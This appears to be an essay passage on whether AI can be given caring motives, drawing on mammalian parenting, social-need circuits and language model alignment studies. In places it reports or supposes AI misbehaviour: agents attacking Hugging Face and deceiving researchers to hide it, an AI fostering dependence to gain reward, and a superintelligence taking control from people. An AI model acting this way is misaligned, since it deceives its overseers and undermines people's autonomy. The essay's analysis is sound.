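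Other critics dislike the plan's picture of motherhood. Rogelberg describes Hinton's plan as giving AI "the qualities of traditional femininity". Marie Boran, writing for TechCentral.ie, considers his view of motherhood dated and would rather rely on governance. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* asks whether a maternal instinct exists. The biology partly supports these critics, since care is neither exclusive to mothers nor automatic in them.

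But mammals do have innate circuits for parenting, so the instinct isn't purely a social invention. Hinton could call it a parental or caregiving instinct without weakening his argument. The criticism is more useful on the role of experience, since virgin rodents become parental partly by spending time with pups and mothers. An engineer who assumed that care is complete at birth might build a copy without the period of learning that makes it work.

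### One history instead of two

Churchland treats the regulation of a body and the care of offspring as stages of one history, although they seem to be rival origins. The vulnerability approach starts from the first and the circuit-copying approach from the second. In *Braintrust* (2011) and *Conscience* (2019), she begins with circuits that keep an animal alive by making hunger, cold and injury unpleasant. Early mammals had helpless young, and on her account evolution modified these circuits so that a threat to the young disturbed the mother much as a threat to herself did. Separation became painful and company pleasant. Later changes extended the same concern to mates, relatives and friends.

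Research on loneliness suggests that mammals regulate company much as they regulate food. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman, Dulac and colleagues, 2025) reports that mice that had lived alone socialised more than usual when they met others again, as a starved animal overeats. The study found two connected groups of cells in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the MPOA. One becomes active during isolation and drives the mouse to seek company. The other becomes active on reunion and signals that the mouse has had enough. Being near another mouse did not satisfy the need without touch.

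This makes the two approaches less opposed, since an innate circuit could work by creating a need. Man and Damasio describe the regulation that Churchland puts first, and Byrnes describes how the brain might connect it to other individuals. Churchland puts a step between these two, in which another's condition comes to count as part of one's own, and Yoshida and Man's coupling is a simple version of that step.

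An agent could need company without being concerned for its companions. If it earned reward by meeting that need, it would gain as much from a miserable companion as from a delighted one. An AI with such a need might keep people talking when they would rather sleep. The cells Liu and colleagues studied also don't show that social need evolved from hunger or from parenting. It could have arisen separately, perhaps because animals are safer in groups.

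Even if Churchland is right, a designer doesn't have to repeat evolution's steps in order. Evolution can only modify animals that already exist, and any surviving animal already looks after itself, so evolution had to build concern for others on top of self-preservation. An engineer could make a machine respond to people's needs without first making it afraid for itself. This one history explains why mammals have both motives, but it doesn't show that concern for others requires self-preservation.

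### Language models

Chatbots did not evolve from ancestors that raised young, and they don't have to regulate a body, yet many of them comfort people and give considerate advice. They learned to do this from human writing and from further training, in which developers reward some kinds of answers over others or supply examples to imitate.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied how far such training carries over to new situations. They tested older versions of the company's model Claude on fictional dilemmas in which a model might misbehave. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behaved well. Training directly on cases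 like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

The advice did not closely resemble the test, so the model probably learned something more general than a list of correct answers. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach care through reasons and examples. But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Some training carries over well, but developers cannot yet count on it.

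Kind words are also poor evidence of how a model will act. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) gives sample answers from a language model that had extra training on compassion. When asked for the most efficient way to convince people to give AI more autonomy, the model replied warmly about understanding human needs and living in harmony. This was more pleasant than the ordinary model's reply, which rambled about AI destroying everyone, but it did not question whether an AI should want to persuade people of this. Hinton gave a harsher example in a September 2026 interview, summarised in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). Agents instructed to exploit a software flaw worked together to attack the AI company Hugging Face, and deceived human researchers to hide it. He said their main concern was still "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

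Mammals do not generalise perfectly either. Prairie voles console cage-mates but not strangers, and rats may free trapped rats of one strain but not another. A machine built on either biological origin could therefore fail in the way Lindsey describes, by caring only in the situations that formed it.

Language models are evidence against the claim that caring conduct requires a parental history or a vulnerable body, but they do not settle whether caring motives require either. The people who wrote the training text had parents, bodies and feelings, so the models may be reproducing the results of mammalian empathy without having whatever produces it. Nobody has yet shown what would keep a language model's conduct caring in situations its training examples do not cover.

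### What care involves beyond empathy

A child learning to ride a bicycle will fall and cry, so a parent who only wanted to prevent distress would never let go of the saddle. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies caregiving, argues that a good carer supports the other person's growing ability to act for themselves rather than aiming at a fixed outcome. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) builds on her work and that of the writer Brian Christian.

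Christian traces how AI researchers went from writing out behaviour by hand to designing rewards, then to having AI learn from demonstrations and from people's preferences between answers. He sees this as an approach to caregiving in two senses. Training an AI resembles raising a child that must eventually cope alone, and the AI may one day become more capable than us and have to look after us. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), a notice of his essay from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), says this history shows both the potential and the limits of machine caregiving. One limit is that preferences are a poor guide to what a person needs, because carers often have to refuse what someone wants now for that person's good.

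This creates a problem that empathy alone cannot solve. A machine could indulge people by always giving them what they asked for, or become a tyrant by overruling them for their own good. Parents may overrule toddlers because toddlers cannot yet judge for themselves, but adults can, and they disagree about what a good life is. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's framing in 2025 for this reason, arguing that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Hinton told his September interviewer that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done.

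Rousse adds that caring is morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel care about their business too. To be ethical, care must also respect people's autonomy, answer to their claims and avoid dominating them. He worries about what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls enfeeblement, in which people hand so much over to machines that they become "passengers on a cruise ship". Rousse thinks the greater loss would be people's own capacity to care, which needs practice. If an assistant writes every difficult letter and settles every choice, its user has fewer chances to work out what matters and commit to it.

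The origin of empathy in infant care may make this problem worse. In Preston's model, the urge to help is strongest when someone is as helpless as a newborn. An AI with the same response would be least motivated to help people who could manage for themselves. If it were rewarded each time it met a need, it could get more reward by keeping people dependent. Human parents can also be tempted to keep their children dependent, but the children usually grow strong enough to leave.
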